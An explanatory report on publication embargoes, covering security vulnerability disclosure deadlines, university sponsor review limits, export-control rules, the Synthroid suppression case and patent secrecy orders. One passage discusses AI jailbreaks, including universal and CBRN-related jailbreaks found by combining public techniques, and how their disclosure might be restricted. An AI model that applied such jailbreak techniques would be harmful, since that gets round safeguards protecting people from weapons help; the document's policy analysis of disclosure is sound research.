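# Publication embargoes on security research: time limits, scope limits and indefinite restrictions

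## What a publication embargo is and why researchers accept one

A publication embargo is a delay in publishing a finding until a set date or event, which the finder either agrees to or has to accept. Companies that fund university research ask for embargoes, and governments and courts have sometimes requested or ordered them. The customs are most settled in computer security, where someone who discovers a flaw in a product usually tells the vendor (the company or project that makes it) privately and withholds the details while the vendor prepares a fix.

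Researchers agree to delay publication because a full account of an unrepaired flaw helps attackers as well as the people who could repair it. But during the delay, users go on relying on a product they would avoid if they knew about the flaw, and an attacker may find it unaided. The debate in the field is therefore mostly about how long to wait and who decides when the wait is over, and few people dispute the need to wait at all.

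### Four settings

An embargo can be described by how long it lasts, what it withholds, whom the finder may tell in the meantime, and who decides when it ends. *Embargo Principles*, from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, covers all four. CERT/CC has passed reports of flaws between finders and vendors since 1988. Its embargoes last from a few days to a few months, and the participants set the exact end date and time at the start. They withhold information about the flaw from everyone outside the case. They keep the group as small as possible, but others may join on the same terms, and telling a newcomer who accepts those terms does not count as publication. The embargo ends at the set time, or earlier if the participants agree, and any participant may leave before then.

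That last freedom separates an embargo of this kind from a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract in which the signer promises to keep specified information secret and can face penalties for breaking the promise. CERT/CC cannot impose such penalties. Its embargoes hold because the same people work together repeatedly, and a researcher who publishes early may not be invited into the next case. A bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws under terms the company sets, also gives researchers a financial reason to keep quiet. Under some bounties, the company also promises not to pursue legal claims against the finder, who can lose that protection by publishing too soon.

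Time and scope limits trade off against each other. A researcher may not mind a long ban on publishing her attack code if she can warn users right away that the flaw exists. CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices* calls this limited disclosure, which gives the public enough information to protect itself but withholds technical details that would speed up an attack.

### How an embargo ends

An embargo with a fixed end date, called a disclosure deadline, ends without anyone's cooperation. In October 2000, CERT/CC announced that it would publish the flaws it received 45 days after the first report, whether or not the vendor had a patch (CERT/CC, 2000). It allowed for a shorter period if attackers were already exploiting the flaw, and a longer one if the repair meant changing a technical standard or the core of an operating system.

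An embargo can also end at an event, most often the release of a fix. BSA, a trade association for software companies, says bug bounties typically require researchers to keep quiet until the vendor has developed, tested and released a remedy. This often works well enough, but the vendor controls when the embargo ends, and it lasts indefinitely if the vendor never releases a fix. Microsoft's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010) added a second event, after which details may come out before the fix: attackers using the flaw. A vendor cannot delay this event by doing nothing, because many independent observers can see an attack.

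Other restrictions end only when the party that wanted them consents. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken*, report such terms in the bug bounties of two AI companies. The company may well agree to publication, but it loses nothing by refusing or not replying, and it has least reason to agree when the finding is most embarrassing. Because there is no deadline after which the researcher can publish anyway, a company that never replies can block publication permanently. This makes the restriction indefinite in effect, even if the contract never uses the word. Pre-publication review, the right to read a paper before it appears, has the same effect if it includes a right to block the paper with no time limit.

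Even HackerOne, which runs a large bug bounty platform, tells companies in its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* rules that it is not appropriate to restrict disclosure arbitrarily, case by case.

If a vendor keeps getting extensions, an embargo with a fixed end date can become one that lasts until the vendor consents to publication. CERT/CC's principles forbid using repeated extensions to delay publication indefinitely. But when a deadline is about to pass, CERT/CC thinks an extension may be better if the vendor has cooperated and has a reasonable explanation. The finder may publish alone if the vendor has had ample time and is not acting in good faith.

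### One flaw, from discovery to publication

Suppose Ines, a security researcher, discovers on 1 March that a popular document viewer runs an attacker's program when a user opens a specially made file.

As far as she can tell, nobody else knows about the flaw, in which case silence protects every user of the viewer. But she has no way to check. If an attacker found the flaw before she did, silence protects that attacker, and users would benefit from a warning not to open files from strangers. Security researchers call the independent finding of the same flaw rediscovery. CERT/CC's *How to Coordinate Vulnerability Disclosures* takes as a working assumption that if one person can find a flaw, somebody else can too.

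On 3 March she reports it to the vendor. Silence gives the vendor time to write and test a fix, which also benefits users. Testing is slow for good reason. Microsoft says that a failure rate of even 1% in its tests could affect millions of customers. Silence also spares the vendor bad press, a benefit that it probably won't mention and that users don't share. Large customers would like to be told so that they could switch the viewer off, but each extra person who knows makes a leak more likely.

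The fix comes out on 20 May and reveals much of what was secret about the flaw. Attackers compare the old version with the new one to see what changed. Google Project Zero (2019), a team at Google that looks for flaws in widely used software, has seen them quickly work out the full details even when vendor and researcher withhold them. Defenders can rarely do that much analysis, so a vendor that doesn't say what it repaired mainly keeps that information from the people who need to decide whether to install the update. CERT/CC calls this a silent fix and considers it far less likely to be widely installed.

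After the vendor releases a fix, there is a patch gap until users install it. Each week that Ines withholds her attack code helps people who have not yet updated, but hearing about the flaw would help those who would update if they knew how bad it was. Project Zero's rule allows 90 days for the fix and, if the vendor meets that deadline, 30 more for installation. Under that rule, Ines would publish on 19 June.

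By then the balance has shifted a long way towards openness. Other researchers can check that the repair works and look for the same mistake elsewhere, and buyers learn something about the product. The few users who still have the old version are worse off. In *Full Disclosure*, Bruce Schneier (2001), a security specialist who then ran a monitoring company, drew this sequence as a graph of danger against time and called the area under the curve the window of exposure. The danger jumps when somebody writes an easy attack tool, falls when the patch arrives, and never quite returns to zero. Both sides of the disclosure debate want the area to be small, but they disagree about whether secrecy or publicity shrinks it.

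### From secrecy to deadlines

The debate over disclosing security flaws has three traditional positions. Under non-disclosure, the finder of a flaw tells nobody, or tells only the vendor. Under full disclosure, she publishes all the details at once, sometimes without telling the vendor first. Under coordinated disclosure, she reports the flaw privately to those who can fix it and publishes later on agreed terms.

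In 1988 a student's program, the Morris worm, spread through several thousand computers, and the US defence research agency DARPA responded by funding the group that became CERT/CC, as Schneier recalled in a 2000 newsletter excerpted by the University of Fribourg. CERT/CC verified reports, alerted vendors and kept flaws secret until a fix was available. Because the embargo ended only with a fix, vendors controlled how long it lasted. By Schneier's account, they felt no urgency, some threatened researchers who wanted to go public, and many flaws went unfixed for years.

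Full disclosure grew out of that frustration. The Bugtraq mailing list, where anyone could post a flaw, started in 1993 because people thought CERT/CC was doing its job poorly, according to a reader's comment relayed by the blog flyingpenguin. By 2000, even some Bugtraq users wanted researchers to disclose flaws more considerately. Duo's *History of Vulnerability Disclosure* describes the RFPolicy, which a researcher called "rain forest puppy" posted to the list that year. It gave vendors five working days to reply to a report, not to fix the flaw, and allowed the finder to publish if no reply came. CERT/CC's 45-day policy followed in October. CERT/CC reasoned that researchers who saw no responsible way to publish were already posting flaws, often with working attack code, to force vendors to act. It would offer them a way to publish but would not distribute the attack code.

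In *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*, Culp (2001), then manager of Microsoft's security response centre, pointed out that Code Red, Nimda and three other worms all used flaws for which somebody had published step-by-step instructions. Some of the worms had copied the published code down to the file names. This is good evidence that attack code helps attackers, but much weaker evidence for longer embargoes, because Culp also says that vendors had released patches before the worms appeared, in some cases as much as a year before. Few people had installed them. Banning publication until a patch was out would therefore not have stopped the worms, though banning the publication of working attack code might have.

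In his reply, Schneier conceded that handing out easy attack tools was irresponsible and that vendors should get advance notice. He also opposed publishing flaws in critical systems that are hard to repair, such as air traffic control. But he insisted that researchers be able to set a publication date a few weeks away and keep to it, and he wanted them to publish enough detail, including demonstration code, that a vendor could not dismiss the flaw as theoretical. So by 2001 the two sides agreed on private notice to vendors, but still disagreed about how much detail to publish and whether a vendor could delay publication by not finishing a fix.

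In 2010 Tavis Ormandy, a Google researcher, publicly disclosed a flaw in Microsoft software five days after reporting it. iTnews, in *Google: Plug critical holes within 60 days*, quotes him as saying he had spent those five days trying to negotiate a fix within 60 days. That July, Google's *Rebooting Responsible Disclosure* (2010) proposed 60 days as the upper limit for fixing critical flaws in widely used software. Google complained that vendors were using the phrase "responsible disclosure" to put off repairs indefinitely. Microsoft dropped the word "responsible" the same month and asked researchers to "coordinate" instead. Its policy still asked the finder to be flexible and try to agree on a timetable with the vendor, whereas Google's 60-day limit also covered cases where they could not agree.

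Google later cut the limit to seven days for critical flaws that attackers were already using, according to Silicon UK's *Google Cuts Down Zero-Day Disclosure Period To 7 Days*. In 2015, Google changed its general deadline to 90 days. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call the result a "hard-won compromise". Researchers gave up immediate publication in exchange for a date that vendors could not veto.

Some of the evidence that deadlines work better than open-ended waiting comes from Google's Project Zero. It says that Google's researchers let vendors set the timing for over a decade, and that many fixes took more than six months while some never came. Google is a party to this debate, though it also receives reports about flaws in its own products. There is very little evidence for the other side. CERT/CC notes that data on the outcomes of non-disclosure are hard to come by, since the flaws are by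 definition hidden.

### Danger that a fix removes, and danger that it does not

A time limit suits a flaw that somebody can repair. Once users have installed the repair to the document viewer, Ines's paper no longer endangers them, and developers can learn from it how to avoid similar flaws. Instructions for making a chemical weapon, however, are as dangerous ten years after publication as on the first day, because no vendor can issue a patch for them. A scope limit makes more sense for such instructions, with researchers withholding those details, permanently if necessary, and publishing the rest.

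AI systems present both kinds of danger. Companies train their models to refuse certain requests and add filters around them. A jailbreak is a technique for getting a model to give help that these safeguards are meant to block, and a universal jailbreak works consistently across many kinds of harmful request. The most serious requests concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A researcher who demonstrates a CBRN jailbreak holds both a technique, which the company can try to block, and the model's answers, which may stay dangerous whatever the company does. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that NDAs cover the harmful answers and the full prompts, but let researchers describe their work at a high level once a fix is in place or a disclosure period has ended. Both work on jailbreak research and have a stake in being allowed to publish it, but their proposal matches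 the distinction between the two dangers fairly closely.

Fixes also reach users differently. A vendor of installed software has to wait for users to install the fix, and CERT/CC's *CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* lists devices with embedded software among the slowest to fix, since some need physical replacement. Companies that run software on their own servers can often protect most customers quickly. When an AI company blocks a jailbreak on its servers, users have nothing to install, so the patch gap largely disappears, and with it the case for another month of silence after the fix. This does not apply to models that people have downloaded, because the company cannot reach those copies. The days before the fix, however, may matter more than they do for ordinary software, because anyone who extracts weapon instructions in that time keeps them after the fix.

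It is less clear when a jailbreak counts as fixed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that companies can usually repair a jailbreak once they know of it, and that some methods block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. They quote Google as saying that such problems need "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Research by one of the two gives Google's view some support. It found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple techniques that were already public, so blocking one leaves many others. Because the techniques are simple and public, other people are also likely to find the same jailbreaks, which weakens the case for keeping any single one secret for long.

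Some jailbreaks also work on several companies' models. A fix by the company that received the report doesn't protect the other companies' models, and the researcher can warn them only if the embargo allows it.

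## University research contracts: how long a sponsor may delay a paper

Companies that pay for university research usually want to read the paper before anyone else. American universities generally agree to this for a limited time and write the terms into a publication clause in the research contract. Much as with software flaws, the party with the most to lose from a finding sees it first, and the clause determines how long that party can delay publication.

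### From manuscript to publication

The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, offer sample contract wording that shows the usual steps. The researchers send the sponsor their manuscript at least 45 days before they submit it to a journal. During that time the sponsor may check the paper for confidential information that it supplied and consider whether the paper describes an invention worth patenting. If the sponsor wants a patent, the researchers wait longer to allow time for filing the application, because in most countries an inventor who publishes before filing loses the right to a patent. According to the National Academies, review and filing together generally take less than 120 days, after which the sponsor has no say over publication.

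Harvard University's *Policy on Publications* (2011) gives sponsors 30 days, or 60 when necessary, before researchers can go ahead with a paper or conference talk. Sponsors may comment but may not unilaterally make or demand changes. Researchers must delete a sponsor's confidential information if they promised to protect it in an earlier agreement. They must also remain free to discuss their results informally with students, collaborators and colleagues, which makes the restriction much narrower in scope than a CERT/CC embargo.

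A sponsor's right to review a paper is easy to confuse with a right to veto it, because the sponsor receives a manuscript in both cases. Iowa State University's *How to Identify Publication Restrictions* has sample clauses of both kinds. One requires researchers to submit drafts for a 30-day review, after which they can publish even if the sponsor has not replied. Iowa State does not count this as a restriction because the review is shorter than 120 days. Another clause forbids researchers to publish anything from the project "without the express written consent of the Agency", so they cannot publish if the sponsor never replies.

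### The limits at five universities

Most universities that publish their rules don't let sponsors veto papers, at least by default. The University of Michigan lets sponsors review papers for "comment (not prior approval)". Indiana University's *Research Funding Imposing Restrictions on Publication* (2013) bars funding that requires the funder's approval to publish, unless the university grants an exception. University policies, including the University of Oregon's *Proprietary Research* (revised 2022) and Arizona State University's *Publication* (2004, revised 2025), differ a good deal on how long a sponsor may take.

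| University | Sponsor's review | Total, including time for a patent | Who can approve more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona State University | 30 days | 90 days | Research administrators, through a publication waiver |
| Harvard University | 30 days | 60 days | Provost's office, after consulting the dean |
| University of Oregon | 60 days | 90 days | Vice president for research |
| University of Michigan | Up to 180 days | 180 days | Vice president for research, after the investigator, department chair and dean |
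| Indiana University | No number given | No number given | Dean, in writing, with a plan for managing the restriction |

Michigan's standard limit on publication delays is 180 days, though a contract can set a shorter one. A longer delay or any requirement for the sponsor's approval counts as a "non-standard" restriction. The university can still accept such terms, but its *Openness in Research and Publications Restrictions* sets out a separate approval process in which the project team has to describe the effect on its members. Indiana bans sponsor vetoes by default but sets no deadline, so each contract there still needs to specify one.

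None of these universities cites evidence that its number is right. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, was fairly open about how it chose its figure. NIH's *Developing Sponsored Research Agreements* (1994) gave guidance to universities that combine NIH grants with company money. The draft had called 30 days a reasonable delay. Several respondents found that too short, so NIH changed it to "thirty (30) to sixty (60) days" and added that universities could choose a shorter or longer period when circumstances called for it. NIH made the change in response to these comments, although it had by then studied 375 agreements from 100 institutions.

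The time limits are best understood as estimates of how long it takes to read a paper and file a patent application. Nobody chose them to allow time for fixing a dangerous product.

Harvard says it wants the delay to be short because results go stale, a competing group may publish first, and a long delay can make it harder to publish in a leading journal.

### Which exceptions universities accept

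Nearly every policy protects confidential data that the sponsor hands over. Oregon requires the sponsor to label its data as proprietary before handing them over, so it can't wait until it has read an unwelcome paper to claim that parts of it are confidential. Michigan distinguishes the sponsor's data from information that the university's own researchers generate, which the sponsor cannot normally treat as confidential. Michigan also refuses any contract that would stop it from disclosing the award's existence, the sponsor's identity and the general purpose of the research.

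Oregon allows more than 90 days only if four conditions hold:

- the principal investigator (the researcher in charge) agrees;
- the extra time is necessary to file or register for intellectual property protection;
- the vice president for research's signatory approves;
- the delay is not reasonably likely to hold up the graduation of any student on the project.

A sponsor that simply wants longer to think about bad results does not qualify.

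Before the 2022 revision, Oregon's rule was stricter, and the university came to think the rule was damaging the academic freedom it was meant to protect. University of Oregon's *Policy Concepts*, the proposal for the change, gave examples. Faculty could not work with tribes that wanted control over their own languages and natural resources. They had trouble joining national research consortia, which publish on a common timetable. The old policy made no allowance for companies that write school or licensing exams and need to keep the questions secret. Some patents also needed a publication delay of more than 90 days.

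Oregon now has a streamlined process for five classes of restriction. They cover cultural property such as tribal stories and medicines; projects run by academic, government or non-profit bodies that have a clear mission to publish; standards bodies that industry does not control; the protection of research subjects, personal information and endangered species; and standardised tests. The vice president's office checks each request and confirms that everyone on the project will agree in writing. Several of these restrictions may never expire, which is reasonable enough, because exam questions are useless once candidates have read them and medical records need as much privacy after 90 days as before.

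Other requests at Oregon go to a committee of mostly faculty, and the vice president makes the final decision. The researchers must show that the work would benefit the public despite the restriction. Indiana has similar tests and presumes refusal in three situations: the restriction serves one company's commercial interests and has no public value, it affects much of the work of graduate students or faculty without tenure, or it closes off a substantial area of inquiry. Deans there must also consider whether a restriction is "time-limited" or indefinite.

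Classified work needs separate approval. Michigan accepts it if its purpose is clearly in the public interest and the work would not compromise the university's teaching mission. Researchers on such a project at least know about the secrecy before they begin, unlike those whom the government asks to withhold a paper they have already written.

Multi-site studies have the longest routine delays. Michigan requires the partners to agree on a "reasonable and determinate" delay at the start. Harvard generally gives the lead centre up to 18 months to publish the combined results before Harvard's own investigators publish theirs. But the contract must let Harvard's investigators publish first if the joint paper is unduly late, or if they need to alert the public to an urgent and significant health or safety problem. Few of these policies include that safety exception, and it would be useful in many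 more.

Students get extra protection because a blocked thesis can prevent them from earning a degree, and they have little power to argue with a sponsor. The University of Nebraska Medical Center's *Openness of Research and Publication of Results* forbids staff to assign graduate students thesis topics that confidentiality agreements might affect, although an official can authorise exceptions. The university also lets researchers waive their own right to publish in special circumstances, but only for specified periods.

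### How a veto can trigger export controls

Universities also have a legal reason to refuse vetoes. US export rules cover knowledge as well as goods, so explaining a controlled technology to a foreign national can count as an export, known as a "deemed export", even in a US laboratory. Universities avoid most problems with this rule through an exemption for fundamental research, meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share.

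The exemption goes back to National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*, which the Reagan administration issued on 21 September 1985. The administration was worried about the Soviet bloc acquiring American technology, but a National Academy of Sciences study had concluded that universities and open scientific communication were only a minor route. The directive therefore made it policy to leave the products of fundamental research unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security required control of federally funded research, agencies were to use classification, and they had to consider whether to classify a project before awarding the money.

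The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US export control agency, sets the current test for civilian technology with possible military uses in its rule on *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*. The rule exempts such research from export controls if the researchers intend to publish and are free to do so. A sponsor can review the manuscript without affecting the exemption if it looks only for patent problems and delays publication only temporarily, or if it looks only for proprietary information that it gave the researchers. Scientists at federal agencies and federally funded research centres can also go through their employer's own review without losing the exemption.

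A sponsor's veto over publication fits none of these. The University of California's *Identify and Safeguard Controlled Information* explains that research no longer counts as fundamental if the sponsor will consider during its review whether to withhold the results. A university can therefore lose the exemption by accepting a veto, even if the sponsor never uses it. The separate rule for military technology, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), likewise does not treat university research as fundamental if the university or its researchers accept other restrictions on publication.

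Florida International University's *Controlled Information & Fundamental Research* warns that research also loses the exemption if the contract requires withholding publication "pending review," or if the review lasts longer than the sponsor reasonably needs to remove its own data. The Bureau of Industry and Security does not say how many days "temporary" means, so universities set their own limits, such as 90 days at UMass Chan Medical School and 120 at Iowa State.

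A project can lose the exemption without becoming illegal or secret, but the university then has to work out whether it needs a licence, which depends on the technology, the recipient's nationality and institution, and the intended use. Arizona State warns of substantial administrative work and penalties. Research regains the exemption once all the restrictions have expired or been removed. A delay with an end date therefore removes the exemption temporarily at most, whereas a veto may remove it permanently.

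NSDD-189 is still in force, but *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes growing pressure in Washington to narrow its protection. One bill in Congress would deny federal money for fundamental research done with certain Chinese institutions. The proposals mainly concern whom researchers work with, and would give company sponsors no new power over papers.

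### Boots and the Synthroid study

The best-known sponsor veto concerned Synthroid, a brand of levothyroxine, which replaces the hormone that an underactive thyroid fails to make. Synthroid was the first synthetic version and dominated a US market worth $600 million a year. Its manufacturer claimed that competing products were not bioequivalent, meaning that they did not deliver the same amount of hormone to the bloodstream. Much of what follows comes from Drummond Rennie's *Thyroid Storm* (1997), an editorial in the medical journal JAMA. Rennie was not a neutral observer, because he was an editor at JAMA and worked at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), where the study took place.

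In 1987 Flint Laboratories, which then made Synthroid, approached Betty Dong, a UCSF pharmacy researcher whose earlier work had favoured the drug. In May 1988 she signed a contract to compare Synthroid with three competitors. The company, which soon became part of Boots Pharmaceuticals, paid $250,000, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Drug Firm Suppressed Test Data for Years, Doctors Say* (1997). The contract made her data confidential and barred her from releasing them "without written consent from Flint Laboratories", a clause Dong assumed was routine.

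Dong's team gave 22 women with underactive thyroids all four products in random order, each for at least six weeks. The investigators, including the statisticians, did not know which product each woman was taking. By the end of 1990 the team had found that all four were bioequivalent, and Dong sent the results to Boots.

Boots spent the next four years attacking the study. It alleged scores of deficiencies, including failures to do things the protocol had never required, and complained to the chancellor and several department heads. Two university investigations in 1992 found only minor problems. Dong's team made many changes to satisfy the company, then submitted the paper to JAMA in April 1994. Five reviewers read it, and JAMA accepted it that November for publication on 25 January 1995.

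On 13 January Dong withdrew her paper. A university lawyer had earlier told her that the contract clause was unlikely to cause trouble, but his successor told her that UCSF would not defend the authors if Boots sued. Boots was about to sell its drug business, and the university feared that the company might claim large damages. BASF bought the business in March for $1.4 billion and made it part of its Knoll subsidiary.

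The veto restricted Dong's team but not the company. In July 1995 company employees published their own reanalysis of her data, without acknowledging her team, and concluded that the products were not therapeutically equivalent. One of the employees was an associate editor of the journal that printed it. The suppressed paper's senior author stayed away from a meeting where the American Thyroid Association debated whether to ask Knoll to release it, partly because the contract forbade him to discuss the study. The association, which got more than 60% of its commercial sponsorship from Knoll, narrowly voted against asking.

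The *Wall Street Journal* reported the story on 25 April 1996. That November the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) concluded that Knoll had misbranded Synthroid, and noted that the company had Dong's results but had not disclosed them. On 25 November Knoll's president met the UCSF chancellor, and Knoll agreed not to block the paper. JAMA published it on 16 April 1997, more than six years after the study ended and almost 27 months later than first planned.

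Knoll apologised for blocking the paper but still maintained that the study was flawed and that publication could have led doctors to put patients on the wrong drug. Rennie acknowledged that individual patients' hormone readings varied even though the averages were similar, which could matter to a doctor considering switching a patient's medication. But publication would have let other specialists judge that objection, and Knoll could have made it in a letter to the journal, as it eventually did.

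The researchers estimated that switching to the cheaper products would save $356 million a year, assuming generics made up half of all prescriptions. The Los Angeles Times put the possible cost of the whole delay at more than $2 billion. Both numbers are uncertain because doctors might not have switched that readily. Patients sued, and Knoll reached a tentative settlement in August 1997 (Daily Bruin, 1997). The Nation put the offer at close to $100 million, well below the estimated savings for a single year. If these figures are roughly right, Knoll may have profited from the veto even after the settlement.

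University of California policy already prohibited such a clause. It gave a sponsor at most 30 days to comment and another 60 to apply for a patent, so a compliant contract would have let Boots delay a paper for at most 90 days after receiving the manuscript. Until 1993, however, there was no general requirement for a central office to review these contracts, and nobody caught the clause before Dong signed. Rennie thought the university should still have supported her or asked a judge to rule on whether the clause was reasonable. The researchers feared a long court fight without the university's support. No lawsuit was needed to keep the paper out of print, and the company denied ever having threatened one.

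A veto this long was probably unusual. In a survey in the same issue of JAMA, almost 20% of about 2,100 life science faculty reported a publication delay of more than six months. Of those, 28%, or about one in twenty of all respondents, said that one purpose was to slow the spread of undesired results, though some of them may have caused the delay themselves. Contract terms that make such a veto possible were more common. Rennie cites a Carnegie Mellon study of university-industry research centres, in which 35% of the agreements let the sponsor delete information from papers and 53% let it delay them. These figures are from the 1990s and may well have changed as universities tightened their screening.

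### When the flaw is in the sponsor's own product

Suppose the maker of an insulin pump pays a university team to study its wireless controls, and the team finds that a stranger nearby can change the dose. An ordinary clause at Arizona State would give the company 30 days to review the manuscript. Harvard would allow up to 60 days, and a Michigan contract could allow up to 180. The company could point out errors and dispute the conclusions, but it could not remove the finding. Oregon allows a longer delay only if someone needs the time to protect intellectual property, so the company could not get one to avoid embarrassment. At Indiana, the company could ask for an exception, but the university presumes against restrictions that merely help one business.

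The company has a better argument for restricting the paper if the team found the flaw by reading confidential source code. It could insist that the paper leave the code out. It would have a much weaker claim to the result of an experiment on the pump, because the researchers produced that information themselves. If the team needed the code to find a flaw but can demonstrate it without the code, a careful contract would say whether the flaw counts as the company's confidential information or the team's own result.

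These clauses are poorly suited to timing publication around a repair. If the fix takes four months, a Harvard team could choose to publish two months before patients have it. If patients are already in danger, the same team may have to wait out the review period before warning the public, because Harvard's urgent-safety exception applies only to the wait for a multi-site paper. In a Canadian case with no such exception, Nancy Olivieri had signed a confidentiality agreement with the maker of a drug she was testing, and came to fear that the drug was endangering patients. She presented her results at a meeting over the company's objections. When Rennie contacted her for his editorial, she declined on her lawyer's advice to speak to him, because she believed she still risked a lawsuit.

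The pump maker could also avoid most of these rules by buying a test instead of funding research. Michigan exempts routine tests and services from its ban on unreasonable publication restrictions, and Indiana requires no exception for service work. If the university agreed that a security test was a routine service, the company could negotiate to keep the results private. If the company hired a private firm, as AI companies do for some of their outside evaluations, the university policies would not apply.

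## Government requests to withhold research: cryptography and bird flu

A company can usually hold back a university paper only if the researchers agreed to that in a contract. Governments sometimes try to restrict finished research, including work they neither commissioned nor funded. US law lets the government do this to inventors who apply for patents, but for most other unclassified research it has had to rely on persuasion.

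### One-year orders with no last year

A patent gives an inventor exclusive rights for a limited time in return for publishing how the invention works. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office compares patent applications with lists of sensitive technologies and shows the relevant applications to defence agencies. If an agency concludes that disclosure would harm national security, the Patent Office must withhold the patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret. When Congress investigated the system in 1980, an inventor who disobeyed risked two years in prison and a $10,000 fine.

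That investigation produced the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), which is still one of the fullest accounts of how the Act works. In fiscal year 1979 the Patent Office received 107,409 applications, showed 4,829 of them to the agencies and issued 243 secrecy orders. Of those orders, 200 covered applications that arrived with classification markings, usually because the government or one of its contractors had filed them, and the other 43 covered unmarked applications.

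Each order lasts one year, but the text of the Act on govinfo requires the Patent Office to renew it for another year whenever the agency that requested it asks. The Act sets no limit on the number of renewals. The inventor can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. Between 1958 and 1980 only three appeals reached the Secretary, and the government withdrew each order before the Secretary had to decide. No court had reviewed whether an order was justified.

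For most of the Act's early history, agencies did not have to ask for renewals, because Congress had provided that orders would stay in force during a national emergency and for six months afterwards. President Truman had declared an emergency in December 1950, and it did not formally end until 1978, so agencies could leave orders in place for 27 years without reviewing them. When they had to justify each order, they renewed 3,300. At the start of 1978, 4,109 orders had been in force, so agencies probably dropped several hundred that nobody was prepared to defend.

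The committee described one secrecy order that outlived its purpose. In 1963 the Patent Office imposed secrecy on an application for radar-absorbing tiles used in the F-111 aircraft. The Air Force declassified the tiles in September 1970, partly because destroying the scrap securely would have cost about $650,000. The order on the patent application, which cost the Air Force nothing to keep, stayed in force until February 1975.

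Even a short order can do lasting damage. David Pelton Moore, who had invented a rubber-based explosive, was under an order for about a year from March 1956. He testified that the order ended the United Mine Workers' interest in financing production. The Act allows inventors to claim compensation, but the Defense Department had received only 29 claims since 1945, roughly one for every thousand orders requested. An inventor barred from describing his invention to buyers will have trouble proving what they would have paid for it.

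The orders are reviewed annually, but most are renewed year after year, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy 2017* (2017). The federation's *Invention Secrecy Activity*, which publishes Patent Office figures, lists 6,471 orders in force at the end of fiscal year 2024, up from 5,915 four years earlier. During fiscal year 2024, agencies added 356 orders and rescinded 40, fewer than one in 150 of those in force when the year began.

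Those totals overstate how often the government silences outsiders. The Patent Office separately counts "John Doe" orders, which fall on private inventors, and it recorded 25 in 2023 and none in 2024. Many of the other orders cover work that the government or its contractors wanted kept secret anyway. The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy 2018* (2018) points out that the government has not released its current criteria, which makes it hard to judge whether the orders are justified.

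### Two secrecy orders in 1978

George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, invented a device for encrypting data. A foundation linked to the university applied for a patent on it in October 1977. On 21 April 1978 Davida received a secrecy order requested by the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency that makes and breaks codes. The order gave no reason, end date or method of appeal. It allowed him to discuss the invention only with agents of the US government.

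Davida could not realistically comply with the order. He first heard of it by telephone, while several students in his office were listening. He had already described some of the work in a grant proposal, and the department secretary might have sent his technical report to anyone who asked. The order required him to name the people who had received the report, which would have drawn his colleagues into the case. He worried that he might have to prove he was not the source of a leak.

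His chancellor protested to the National Science Foundation (NSF), which had funded the research, and newspapers across the country covered the story. The Patent Office withdrew the order in June, less than two months after imposing it. Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, later called it a well-meaning attempt to hold a line that had already been passed. The NSA said it would not have sought an order if Davida had simply published in an academic journal. The Act applied to him because his university wanted a patent, and it would not have covered a more dangerous paper by someone who did not want one.

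At about the same time, the NSA obtained an order against Carl Nicolai and two other inventors in Seattle. They had designed the Phasorphone, an inexpensive voice scrambler for citizens' band and marine radio that could be adapted for telephones. According to Reason's *Data Privacy*, several companies were interested in it when the order arrived with no explanation of who had asked for it.

The NSA's experts disagreed about whether to keep the device secret. *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (Schneier, 2021) quotes an internal history in which the research directorate and the directorate responsible for protecting US communications opposed secrecy. Howard Rosenblum, a senior official, noted that Nicolai's techniques were well known and that so many similar systems were public that it was "too late to try to close the door". The operations directorate, however,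 wanted a secrecy order. Inman told Congress that the Act had forced him to make a quick decision.

Nicolai accused the NSA of trying to limit Americans' privacy, and he and his partners publicised their case. The Patent Office lifted the order on 11 October 1978, after nearly six months, and the inventors received their patent in February 1980. Inman said, with some justification, that the dispute had been good advertising for the scrambler.

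Afterwards the NSA required a board of its most senior employees to agree before it sought another order. It also reviewed its earlier orders, rescinding 62 in a single year and keeping seven. Six of the seven covered cryptographic inventions from the 1930s, including work by William Friedman, the leading American codebreaker of his time. Inman said that this "brilliant work" still deserved protection, a claim outsiders had no way to check.

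### The NSA's voluntary review

The NSA also wanted a say over papers, which the Act did not give it. It gave three main reasons: foreign governments might learn to use codes it could not break, they might discover that their existing codes were weak, and a paper might happen to describe a principle behind American codes. Codes also stay in use for a long time. According to Wallerstein's *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (1982), the NSA was then designing equipment meant to last until 2030, and some of what it was using dated from soon after the Second World War. On the NSA's account, a paper that exposed the design of its machines could do harm for decades, far longer than the 90 days a software vendor might need to repair a flaw.

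Secrecy about cryptography could harm businesses as well as academic cryptographers. Banks and other companies were starting to depend on electronic communications and needed good encryption to prevent fraud. Wallerstein noted that foreign agents might even cause economic chaos by manipulating poorly protected data, so too much secrecy could itself harm national security.

In 1980 the American Council on Education, which represents universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group to look for a compromise. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. Davida was a member. The group considered requiring authors to submit their papers to the NSA but rejected the idea, partly because it could not assess how much secrecy was necessary. Its members had not sought security clearances and had agreed to work on the assumption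 that some restriction was needed.

In 1981 it recommended a voluntary system instead. An author would send a paper to the NSA when submitting it to a journal. The NSA would return it promptly with any requests for changes, deletions or delay, and explain them as far as it could. An author who disagreed could go to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. The author and the journal could still publish regardless of the committee's decision.

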